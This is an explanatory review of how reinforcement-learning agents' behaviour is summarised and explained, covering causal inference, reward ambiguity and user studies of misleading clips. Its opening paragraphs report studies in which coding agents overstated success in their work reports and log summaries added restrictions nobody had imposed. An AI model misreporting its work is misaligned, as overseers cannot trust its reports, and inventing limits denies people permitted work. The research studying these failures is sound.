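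Agents also misreport what their work achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims, or 69.3%, overstated success. One agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. The change had no effect because the user's search screen still requested 100 results. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found 679 user reports of agents misstating what they had done, which is 10.3% of the failure reports it analysed, not of all runs.

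These figures count undisclosed gaps and false claims about what an agent did or achieved. Invented reasons are harder to count, because a log contains no correct reason to compare them with. The agent's own stated reasoning can't safely be used as the correct reason. *Project Ariadne* (2026) made an agent accept a false premise, that humans do not cause climate change, at the start of its reasoning. The agent's final answer hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.97 to the original. In that case, the premise in the log did not produce the answer, and a summary that presented it as the reason would have been wrong.

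A clearer display of the log is an alternative to a summary. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' runs, including where an error was and what caused it. They were more accurate and faster with a visual layout of the steps than with the ordinary text log. But *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites earlier experiments in which an interface designed for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

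Programs also summarise logs for agents, and the error rates for those summaries do not carry over to reports written for people. When an agent's working memory fills up, it may write itself a summary and continue from that, so a mistake in the summary changes what the agent does next rather than what a person believes. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) compared such summaries with a separate list of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of them contained a restriction that nobody had imposed, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained a permission that nobody had given. The true rates may be higher, since the readers checked only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged.

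Other summaries are used in a calculation. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to condense coding agents' logs. The condensed logs help them estimate an agent's score on a large set of tasks from a small sample. They tested how accurate these estimates were, not whether the summaries helped people understand the agent.

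### What the word "because" adds

Suppose a language model summarises captions from five clips like those in the earlier example, where the car always changes lane with a lorry ahead. Each sentence below would read naturally in the summary, but only the first can be checked against the clips alone.

| Sentence | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| In all five clips, the car changed lane with a lorry ahead. | Nothing |
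| The car usually changes lane when there is a lorry ahead. | The same pattern holds in the rest of its driving |
| The car changed lane because there was a lorry ahead. | Without the lorry, it would have stayed in its lane |
| The car changed lane to avoid being held up. | It expected a delay, and that expectation tipped the choice |

If the car was moving over for an exit, the third sentence is false, and even a careful summary of the captions would not reveal the mistake.

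Text can make a causal claim without using the word "because". According to one SySLLM summary, an agent opens the red door before the blue one, "optimizing reward accumulation". The record shows the order in which the agent opened the doors, but not why it chose that order. Another summary states that an agent's limited field of vision heavily influences its decisions. This is very likely true, since Admoni and colleagues built that agent to see only a three-by-three area, but a reader who had only the captions would have to take it on trust.

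Instructions to the language model can discourage such claims or invite them. Duan and colleagues tell their model to describe observable actions and edits without inferring reasoning that is not in the log. *GenMem* (2026), which summarises runs for an agent's memory, tells the model not to invent evidence, but also to identify which steps most affected the answer and, after a failure, where the run probably went wrong. A guess at the cause may be useful to an agent that can test it by trying again, but someone reading a finished report may have no way to test it.

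## Why a summary does not establish causes

A clip shows a situation, an action and what came next. To know why the agent acted, a viewer would also have to know what it would have done in a different situation. Judging whether the action did any good requires knowing what would have happened after a different action. The clip may not reveal the agent's goal either, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Even a long recording can leave these questions unanswered.

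### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) likens them to seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | A question about the motorway car |
|---|---|
| Observation | How often does it change lane when there is a lorry ahead? |
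| Intervention | How often would it change lane if someone put a lorry ahead? |
| Counterfactual | It changed lane behind a lorry just now. Would it have done so without the lorry? |

In symbols, the three levels are

P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(yₓ | x′, y′).

The last is the probability that the outcome would have been y if the cause had been x, given that the cause was actually x′ and the outcome was y′.

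Bareinboim and colleagues define observation, intervention and counterfactuals using a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from other variables and from chance factors outside the model. In observation, every rule runs as usual. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. A counterfactual is the result of making the same kind of replacement while keeping the chance factors from the actual case.

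A simple example is a roll of two dice in which an observer learns only the sum and the difference. If the observer sees a sum of 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. If the observer instead decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 remains one in six.

A medical example shows how badly observed outcomes can misrepresent an action's effect. A drug helps the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors cannot see who is resistant, but they usually give the drug to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to the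 people it helps.

The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. In the model, the answer is about 2%. No experiment could measure this directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it only because they had written down every rule in the model. Counterfactuals are easier to test with simulated agents, because some simulators can restore a saved moment and repeat the same chance events.

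Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels unanswered. Clips of an agent's ordinary behaviour are first-level data, however many there are. The theorem applies to data used alone, and someone who already knows part of how a system works can often combine that knowledge with observations to reach a causal conclusion. A viewer who decides that the car changed lane because of the lorry has therefore added an assumption that may be sensible, but watching the clips doesn't test it.

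### Which feature the agent responded to

Suppose a car's log contains 1,000 states. In 100 of them, a pedestrian is on a marked crossing, and the other 900 contain neither a pedestrian nor a crossing. The log would be the same whether the car's policy was to brake for pedestrians, for crossings, for either, or only when both are present.

| The car brakes for | Pedestrian on a crossing | Neither | Pedestrian, no crossing | Empty crossing |
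|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes | Drives on |
| Crossings | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes |
| Either one | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes |
| Only both together | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

The log covers only the first two situations, in which all four policies agree. A viewer could not tell the policies apart even by watching all 1,000 states, so no rule for choosing clips from the log would help.

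This problem differs from the drug example, where resistance was a hidden influence. If a policy chooses its action from the recorded state alone, we learn as much from observing it in a state as from putting it there. The log doesn't show which policy the car follows because the states where the policies would act differently never occurred. Someone has to create such a state, for example by placing a pedestrian on the road away from any crossing. A car that brakes only for crossings will drive on, but a car that stops may brake for pedestrians or for either feature, and a second test with an empty crossing is needed to find out which.

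Suppose that one of the 1,000 states did contain a pedestrian away from a crossing. The complete log would show whether the car brakes there, but five states drawn at random would include that state only 0.5% of the time. A viewer would have to watch 500 states to have an even chance of seeing it. HIGHLIGHTS might do better if the car reacts to pedestrians, because the state would score highly, along with the hundred other states that contain pedestrians. But a car that has learned to respond only to crossings would probably estimate little difference between its best and worst actions on that stretch of road, so the algorithm would tend to leave out the one state that exposes the fault.

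Programs that learn by copying an expert are in much the same position as a viewer of a summary, and they sometimes mistake an effect of an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two programs that learn to drive from the same recordings. One can see the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other has the dashboard masked out. Both reproduce the recorded driving well, but on the road the program that sees the dashboard drives worse, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

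De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. The learners predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly, even on recordings they had not trained on. When they acted for themselves, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the others did but played worse.

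They also reproduce results from an earlier study of simulated driving, in which one learner could see the car's recent path and the other could not.

| Measure | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the overall pattern fits the Atari results. The learners were programs that lacked the knowledge people have about brake lights. Still, the experiments show that a wrong idea of the cause can fit every recorded action, and even predict further recordings, as long as they come from the same source.

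If any subset of a situation's n features might influence the action, there are 2ⁿ possible explanations, which is more than a million for 20 features. De Haan and colleagues point out that switching the brake light on and off would show that it does not cause the expert to brake, because the expert's braking would not change. Their own method is less direct. It trains one network that can act on any subset of the features, then narrows down the subsets by asking the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the rewards it earns.

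A robot that learns to pick up a cup can make a similar error without any misleading light. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a bowl is in the same position relative to the cup in every demonstration, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. It would then grasp the cup every time while the bowl stayed in that position, but fail once someone moved the bowl.

The cause may also lie outside the clip. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe an agent in a grid world that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. It moves right because it picked up the blue key earlier and the blue lock is to the right. A clip that begins after the agent picked up the key would show the move without the event that explains it. Gajcin and Dusparic add that an agent's plans and unexpected outside events can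 be causes, and that existing summary methods do not look for moments when a goal changes or an event disrupts a plan.

### What another action would have led to

A viewer may also want to know whether the agent's action made things better. Records of behaviour can sometimes show this if they contain the right information. In the drug example, they would need to include blood pressure, because the records were misleading when they mixed patients with and without high blood pressure. Survival calculated separately for the two groups is as follows.

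| Patients | Share of all patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 24% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76% | 2% | 31% |
| Everyone, weighted by share | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The bottom row matches the true effects of giving the drug to everyone or to nobody, although it uses only the doctors' records. Two conditions make this possible.

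The recorded information has to be complete. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states that the action must depend only on the recorded context and perhaps on unrelated chance, so whoever chose it did not use other information relevant to the outcome. In this example, recording blood pressure meets the requirement. If the doctors had also considered which patients looked robust without recording it, the calculation could go wrong again.

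The records also need *overlap*, meaning that each alternative being compared has some chance of occurring in every kind of situation. In the example, the doctors depart from their usual practice 10% of the time, so both groups include treated and untreated patients. If they had never departed from it, all patients with high blood pressure, and no others, would have received the drug. Two of the four survival rates would then be missing, however many patients were recorded.

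The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose the motorway car overtakes 80% of the lorries it meets and stays behind the other 20%, choosing at random. An analyst who wants to know how it would fare if it always stayed behind can ignore the overtakes and count each of the other cases five times. The general rule gives each recorded action the weight

π̄(a | s) ÷ π(a | s),

where π is the policy that produced the records and π̄ is the policy the analyst wants to evaluate. Staying behind has a probability of 1 under the new policy and 0.2 under the old one, which gives the weight of 5.

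*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) explains that the weights multiply over a series of decisions. If the car meets five lorries on each trip, it stays behind all five on about one trip in 3,125, and that trip has to represent 3,125 others. Overlap exists in principle but helps little unless the log is enormous. According to *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025), overlap typically fails in practice because sequences like this are very rare or because rules nearly always prescribe the same action.

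If the car always overtakes, the weight for staying behind is 1 divided by 0, so the calculation fails. No formula can fix this, because the data contain no information about rewards in the regions they don't cover (*DOLCE*, 2025). Analysts often drop the uncovered cases, but this changes the question, and those cases may be the ones that matter. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) gives an example in which a treatment would raise a patient's score by one but nobody ever receives it, so the records would look the same if the treatment lowered the score by one.

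Many trained agents are deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in a given state, so a summary of their trajectories can't show what a different action would have led to. A method for comparing policies in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) explicitly excludes records from a policy that never takes an action the analyst wants to evaluate. Even agents that keep some randomness tend to act less randomly when the stakes are high. Huang and colleagues' entropy test for critical states selects the states where the agent's choice of action is least random, so a summary built from those states shows the moments when alternative actions are rarest.

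Recording more detail does not fully solve the problem. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes a trade-off. Each added feature makes the records less likely to omit something important, but it also divides the cases more finely, so fewer situations include every action. Full overlap is also impossible when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, because no log can contain every angle.

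Even a log that meets both conditions yields only average effects. Suppose 20% of trips end late if the car overtakes and 20% end late if it stays behind. Overtaking may make no difference to any trip, perhaps because roadworks further on delay the same trips either way. Or it may make some trips late and prevent an equal number of others from being late. Both cases produce the same averages, so a viewer cannot use the averages to answer the counterfactual question of whether the car in the clip would have arrived on time had it stayed behind.

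Five clips are too few for any of these calculations. If the car stays behind 20% of lorries, five encounters chosen at random will include no such case about a third of the time. The clips are also not a random sample. Suppose a lorry is close ahead in 10% of moments and an exit is near in 10%, independently of each other, and the algorithm picks only moments with at least one of the two. In the full log, an exit is equally likely to be near with or without a lorry. Among the moments the algorithm can pick, an exit is near in 10% of those with a lorry and in all of those without one. A viewer could easily conclude that lorries and exits rarely occur together, even though the selection rule created that pattern.

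### Which goal lies behind the behaviour

Knowing an agent's goal would help a viewer predict what it will do in other situations, but behaviour is weak evidence of goals. Ng and Russell (2000) note in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that the same policy can be optimal under many reward functions. In the extreme case, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is equally good.

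In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much remains unknown even with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is a change to the rewards that cancels out over time:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ gives each state a number. For instance, a car might earn five extra points whenever it enters the right-hand lane and lose five whenever it leaves that lane or ends its journey there. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the gains and losses cancel on any complete trip that starts in another lane. The best way to drive is the same with or without them. Someone who saw the reward function might think the car had a taste for the right-hand lane, but nothing in its driving would confirm this.

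That ambiguity does little harm, because the same behaviour is optimal under both reward functions in other environments too. Ambiguity about states the agent never visits is more serious. Skalse and colleagues show that observing an optimal policy leaves the reward in those states almost unconstrained. If the car has never met a pedestrian away from a crossing, its record fits both a reward function that penalises hitting one and a reward function with no such penalty. The main restriction is that the unvisited states cannot be so attractive that the car should have gone there. Even a large reward in an unvisited state would fit the record if an equally large penalty for entering that state cancelled it out.

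Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour when conditions change, even in familiar states. Suppose when the car brakes on a dry road, it stops in time 90% of the time and slightly late otherwise. One reward function gives 0 for stopping in time and −10 for stopping late. Another gives −1 in both cases. The average is −1 under each, so both lead to the same driving. On a wet road where half the stops are late, the averages become −5 and −1, and an agent with the first reward function has a much stronger reason to slow down earlier. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new conditions change what an action leads to, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward. The result assumes that rewards may depend on the next state, as they do here.

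Methods that choose clips for a viewer who infers goals avoid most of this ambiguity by limiting the possible goals in advance. The viewer of the delivery robot knew that only steps and mud counted, so two clips could narrow the penalty for mud to a small range. A person watching an unfamiliar agent does not know which features count, so the clips can teach the right goal only if that person happens to consider the right features.

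Watching an agent in varied conditions helps identify its goals more than watching extra footage of the same conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this for agents that are rewarded in training for keeping some randomness in their choices. Observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, reduces the ambiguity about what that reward is. A viewer may therefore learn more about a car's goals from a few clips of wet and icy roads than from hours of driving on dry ones.

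### What can be said for summaries

HIGHLIGHTS does use information about actions the agent did not take. Its importance score depends on the values of those actions, and each value describes what would follow from an intervention that made the agent take that action now.

Amir and Amir showed people the states and the actions taken, but not these values. A viewer who knew how moments were selected could infer from a moment's inclusion that some action looked much worse to the agent, but not which action or why. If the values were displayed, viewers would learn what the agent expected from each alternative, but not what would have happened, because the values are only the agent's estimates. These estimates are likely to be least reliable for actions the agent has seldom tried.

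Inaccurate values can still explain a choice. If an agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value, it changed lane because it estimated a higher value for changing than for staying, even if both estimates were wrong. Showing the values would provide this causal explanation, but it would not show whether the lorry or the exit sign made the estimate high, which is usually what the viewer wanted to know.

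A summary with varied clips can still rule out some causes. One clip of the car braking for a pedestrian on an open road can refute the idea that it brakes only at crossings, provided that nothing else in the scene could have made it brake. In the example with four policies, each new combination of pedestrian and crossing halves the number of candidates, so two clips would leave only one. If an agent responds to one or two obvious features, a good selection of clips could therefore rule out many of the possible causes.

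The method quickly becomes inadequate as situations become more complex, since five clips cover at most five of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. The log also has to contain the revealing combinations. Existing diversity rules may discard useful comparisons. The best evidence about the pedestrian would be two scenes that match in every other respect, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV treats such a pair as near-copies and tends to keep only the more important one. Clips that differ in many ways cover more kinds of situation, but they make it harder to tell which difference changed the agent's action.

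Finally, many predictions need no causal knowledge. If every pedestrian the car will ever meet is on a marked crossing, a viewer who wrongly thinks it brakes for crossings will still predict its braking perfectly. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a correlate does no harm while conditions stay the same, and Skalse and colleagues say that ambiguity about a reward does no harm when every candidate reward leads to the same result. This largely justifies using summaries for the task on which Amir and Amir tested them. Participants had to choose the better of two players of the same game, which they could do without knowing what either player was responding to.

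The defence is limited because clips chosen for importance are a poor sample of familiar conditions. Milani and colleagues observe that such clips tend to show extreme behaviour and not how the parts of an agent's behaviour fit together. Frost and colleagues warn that even the most informative clips from training may reveal little about what an agent does once conditions change, which is when people's predictions are most likely to be wrong. A developer who wants to stop the car braking at empty crossings also needs to know why it brakes, even if they can predict when it will.

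The viewer may not even notice that conditions have changed. If the car brakes for crossings but the viewer believes it brakes for pedestrians, a person stepping out between two parked vans will seem to the viewer like any other pedestrian. The car will not brake, because there is no crossing there.

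## Experiments on what viewers wrongly infer

A few experiments have tested what viewers do when asked about situations the clips did not cover, or about goals and causes the clips did not reveal. Viewers who realise that the clips leave a question open could decline to answer it.

### Showing the agent in places it would not normally reach

Frost and colleagues tested whether people who had watched ten clips could predict how an agent would behave from a new starting point. The agent, like the one in their example, always started in the top-left of four connected rooms. From a different room, it usually failed to reach its goal. (The paper gives the test room as the bottom-right in one sentence and the top-right in the next.)

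One group saw ten runs drawn at random. A second group saw runs containing the ten states where the agent's choice of action was least random, which is how the entropy test identifies critical states. All of these runs began in the agent's usual starting room, and none entered the test room.

The third group saw what Frost and colleagues call counterfactual trajectories. To make one, a program runs the agent as usual until a random moment, when a separate exploration policy takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent somewhere else. The original policy then takes control again, and the viewer watches what the agent does from there. In Pearl's terms, this is an intervention rather than a counterfactual.

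Frost and colleagues start clips from states reached by an exploration policy, because the agent could reach those states too. Placing the agent in a random state would be simpler, but in many environments it could never reach most of those states, so clips from them would be uninformative. Ideally, the starting states would match the ones the agent will start from in use. Nobody knows those in advance, so Frost and colleagues aim for an even spread over all reachable states, though a user who knows which are likely could steer the exploration towards them. In the experiment, they handwrote an exploration policy that picked a reachable state at random and navigated to it. In a more complex environment, a program would have to learn to explore, and it might miss some regions.

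The method can cover only some of the ways in which conditions might change.

| Change between training and use | What Frost and colleagues expect |
|---|---|
| The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training | The clips help (the only case they tested) |
| It starts somewhere it could not have reached | The clips are unlikely to help |
| Part of a wall is missing, but the agent hardly registers the difference | The clips help, because the agent acts as if the wall were there |
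| Actions have different effects everywhere | The clips are unlikely to help |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | The clips show what the agent does afterwards, but not the new effects |

For the motorway car, snow on every road would be a change of the fourth kind, and a single icy bridge would be a change of the fifth kind. Clips recorded on dry roads could not show the car skidding on the bridge, but they might show what it does once it is at an odd angle in the wrong lane.

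### Scores below chance

Frost and colleagues gave people two tasks. In the first, people watched the start of a run in the test room and tried to pick which of three videos showed what the agent really did next. In the second, they predicted whether an agent would reach its goal. Each person answered ten questions.

| Clips shown | Recognised the agent's behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
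|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| From explored states | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

On the first task, people who saw clips from explored states did significantly better than the other two groups, but hardly better than guessing. The other two groups did far worse than guessing, probably because of the wrong options. For these, Frost and colleagues had designed one policy that always succeeded in the test room and another that failed in a visibly different way from the real agent. People who had repeatedly seen the agent reach its goal probably chose the video that showed it succeeding. The paper reports only the share of correct answers, so it doesn't confirm this, but it mentions as an informal observation that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation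 will do well everywhere.

Each group had only ten people, and one person's ten answers are not independent, since someone with a wrong idea of the agent may get every question wrong. Still, the 4% is hard to explain by chance. If everyone answered every question, at least six of the ten people got none right, and a person who guesses has only a 1.7% chance of getting none right. The 36% is much less certain. If individual scores in that group had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the true average could lie anywhere between about 15% and 58%. The first task also used a single agent and two wrong options that the researchers made up, so different wrong options might have produced quite different scores.

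The three groups did not differ significantly on the second task, but with about 20 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The task used two agents, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and one that could succeed only from the bottom-right. If the questions covered the four rooms equally, a person who answered "fail" every time would have scored 75%, which is higher than any group's score.

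The clips for the first two groups all began in the top-left room. A viewer who assumed each agent would do equally well everywhere would therefore have been right 25% of the time about the first agent and 75% about the second, or 50% overall if both came up equally often. The actual scores of 63% and 64% are somewhat higher, so this assumption cannot explain all the answers.

The third group's scores are harder to explain, because those people had watched the agents in the rooms they were asked about. Including the missing situations in the clips was not enough to make them predict well. Frost and colleagues point out that workers on Mechanical Turk probably have little experience of reinforcement learning and little time to study an agent.

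People make a similar mistake about language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which people used an agent's performance on one task to guess how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was a person and poorly when it was a language model. When people expect a machine's competence to carry over between tasks, they may therefore be misapplying a habit that works well for judging other people.

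### Recognising an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what an agent was trying to achieve. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The first earned a point for every dot it ate, and the second earned a point for every energy pill and ghost. The third earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for each step, so it did best by dying quickly.

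Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each, choosing from the four goals every time. The first was a video of what the agent had done from a similar moment during training. The second was a chart and description of the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps, and the third was a sentence describing its next action. The fourth was a saliency map made with the method from *Explain Your Move*, which had helped chess players solve puzzles.

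| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar behaviour | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Viewers chose from four possible goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They did clearly better than that for every goal only with the video, and even then they were wrong almost half the time. They recognised the agent whose goal was pills and ghosts in 69% of cases but the dot-eater in only 41%. For the dot-eater, the wrong answer "pills and ghosts" was chosen more often than the right one, 46 times against 41. An agent clearing a maze of dots also runs over energy pills, so its reward can be ambiguous from a short clip even with only four options.

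The agent whose goal was to die was also hard to recognise. With the video, 45 answers were correct, while 28 gave its goal as eating pills and ghosts and 21 as survival. Running towards a ghost may look like hunting it. People seemed reluctant to believe that an agent would try to lose. When they had only a description of the next action, they chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, though each was correct 100 times. This preference may explain much of their relatively good score for the surviving agent in that condition (46.5%). Towers and colleagues suggest such a bias but say it needs more research.

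The other two explanations, a chart of expected rewards and saliency maps, both failed. The chart helped with the agent whose goal was to die (50.5%) because that was the only goal with negative rewards and viewers could identify it from the sign alone. The saliency maps led people towards particular wrong answers, and the most popular choice was incorrect for all four agents.

Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy, as in the 2018 HIGHLIGHTS experiments. Across all four explanations, people said they were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers, and 38% of those answers were right. Confident answers were somewhat more accurate than unconfident ones when people saw the video, but when they saw the description of the next action, only 21% of their 48 very confident answers were right. People also rated that description almost as highly as the video for helping them understand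 the agent's goal (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), although their answers with it were barely more accurate than guessing. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such ratings show users' opinions of an explanation, not whether it works.

The study gives little evidence about how well HIGHLIGHTS would do. A program chose each video because it began from a moment similar to the one in the question, not because the moment was important, and a single video does not summarize a policy. Videos also contain far more information than a sentence about one action, so their lead is unsurprising. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, that the study had no attention checks after the start, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly.

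Viewers who know which rewards matter can still misjudge how large they are. Narayan collected the mistakes people in an earlier study had made when predicting a delivery robot's route. In one test, most of the wrong routes went through mud that the robot would have avoided, as if crossing it carried a smaller penalty than two extra steps. Narayan then taught 39 people about two robots and asked some of them to correct wrong routes like these or to explain their own predictions. Neither exercise significantly improved predictions in new layouts, immediately or a day later.

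### Clips that are accurate but misleading

An accurate clip can lead people to the wrong choice when it comes from too narrow a set of conditions. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid world with lava. After each round, a program proposed a new policy that matched the corrections better. People watched the old and new policies side by side on one board and decided which to keep. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards.

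Some participants saw the two policies on the board they had just been correcting, while others saw them on a board chosen because the policies' scores differed most there. When the new policy was worse, the first group chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the second (p = 0.0002). The new policy had often improved on the familiar board but not on others. Participants had been told that updates could make the agent worse, but they evidently still generalised from what they saw. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants did not seem to notice what was missing.

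This is the strongest evidence of its kind, since 280 people took part and each made several choices. It shows that the selection of clips matters a great deal when people judge behaviour in other settings. However, the program that made the better selection could run both policies on other boards and already had the rewards needed to score them, an advantage that a designer may lack.

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) tested whether people could use HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips to find what triggered a change in an agent's behaviour. Their motorway agent drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car just below it on the screen, then tried to crash into other cars. Of the thirteen graduate students asked to find the trigger, five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and eight could request clips that matched a description, such as the car starting in a particular lane.

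After two example videos, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS participants had the correct trigger among their hypotheses. Three of the five later dropped it for a vaguer answer. They could not ask for clips that would have shown whether it was correct, such as one of the car in the second lane with nothing below it. One said that watching a hundred videos would not help "because I need to refute". Some also complained that the clips showed moments close to a crash without the events leading up to it, as one would expect when clips are selected for high stakes. In the other group, five people considered the correct trigger at some point, and four of them confirmed it and gave it as their answer. With so few people, these numbers are only suggestive, but the participants' remarks show why a fixed set of clips made the task hard.

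Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, also tested whether viewers could tell what had made an agent fail. Their agents had learned to make coffee in a game world that never changed. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed. After seeing a video and four still images, 33 people tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. They were right 26.5% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Another 37 people, who also saw generated pictures of what the agent had expected to find, were right 64.9% of the time.

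The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe did not need. Only one of the 33 people who relied on the video and stills identified it. An unnecessary object looks irrelevant to a person who knows the recipe, but this agent had come to depend on it. The study shows that people watching such a failure are likely to miss this kind of dependence, but not how often it arises, because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents to be this brittle.

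### What the tests add to the logical argument

When a set of clips fits several policies or goals equally well, even a careful viewer can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Real viewers can do worse than chance, because they favour one candidate by assuming that a competent agent stays competent, that it tries to survive, or that it uses the same objects a person would. A designer therefore can't count on viewers to stay uncertain about behaviour the summary doesn't show.

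Adding clips of the missing situations helped in Frost and colleagues' first task, mostly by removing a false impression, but people still could not reliably recognise the agent's behaviour. Solomon and colleagues' approach of choosing a revealing comparison was much more effective, perhaps because viewers only had to say which of two policies was better. Specialists also find prediction difficult. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained agents can keep pursuing a goal coherently in unfamiliar environments, and that researchers lack a predictive understanding of how this behaviour arises.

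The evidence on HIGHLIGHTS itself has a large gap. Rachum and colleagues list four recent studies that compared several explanation methods by how accurately people answered questions. These include the studies by Frost and colleagues and by Towers and colleagues, neither of which used HIGHLIGHTS clips. Most of the tests also forced people to pick an answer. Someone who picked the successful continuation in Frost and colleagues' first task may have firmly believed in it or merely thought it the least unlikely of the three options. Letting people answer "the clips don't show this" would separate these cases and directly measure how often viewers recognise the limits of what they have seen.

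## Showing what would have followed another action

Ordinary clips show only the path the agent took. With a simulator, a designer can add a path that starts from the same moment with a different action, so the viewer can compare two outcomes instead of imagining one. The earliest of the methods below compares two agents. Later ones compare an agent's choice with an action it rejected, or rerun language-model agents to find which step caused a failure.

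### Comparing two agents from the same moment

HIGHLIGHTS summaries can make different agents look alike, because competent agents may treat the same moments as important and act the same way in them, even if their policies differ elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir therefore introduced DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that looks for moments when two agents would act differently.

One agent, the leader, plays as usual. In every state, the program checks what the other agent, the disagreer, would do. When their choices differ, the disagreer plays on alone for a fixed number of steps while the program records where it goes. The program then returns the disagreer to the state where their choices differed and follows the leader to the next disagreement. Each disagreement yields two paths of equal length from the same state.

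A long game may contain far too many disagreements to show, so the program ranks them by where the paths end:

importance = |[V₁(x) + V₂(x)] − [V₁(y) + V₂(y)]|.

Here x is the last state on the leader's path and y is the last state on the disagreer's. V₁ and V₂ are the values that the leader and the disagreer give a state. Each is divided by that agent's largest action value, because the two agents may use different scales. Suppose the leader overtakes a lorry and ends on open road, which the leader values at 0.8 and the disagreer at 0.7. The disagreer ends up stuck behind the lorry, which the leader values at 0.5 and the disagreer at 0.6. The score is (0.8 + 0.7) − (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.4.

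Amitai and Amir also considered scoring how strongly each agent preferred its own action to the other's. But agents can disagree strongly and still reach the same state a few moves later, for example if one goes up and then right while the other goes right and then up. Comparing the last states gives such a disagreement a score of zero. This comparison ignores rewards collected on the way, so a detour that loses reward but ends in the same place also scores zero.

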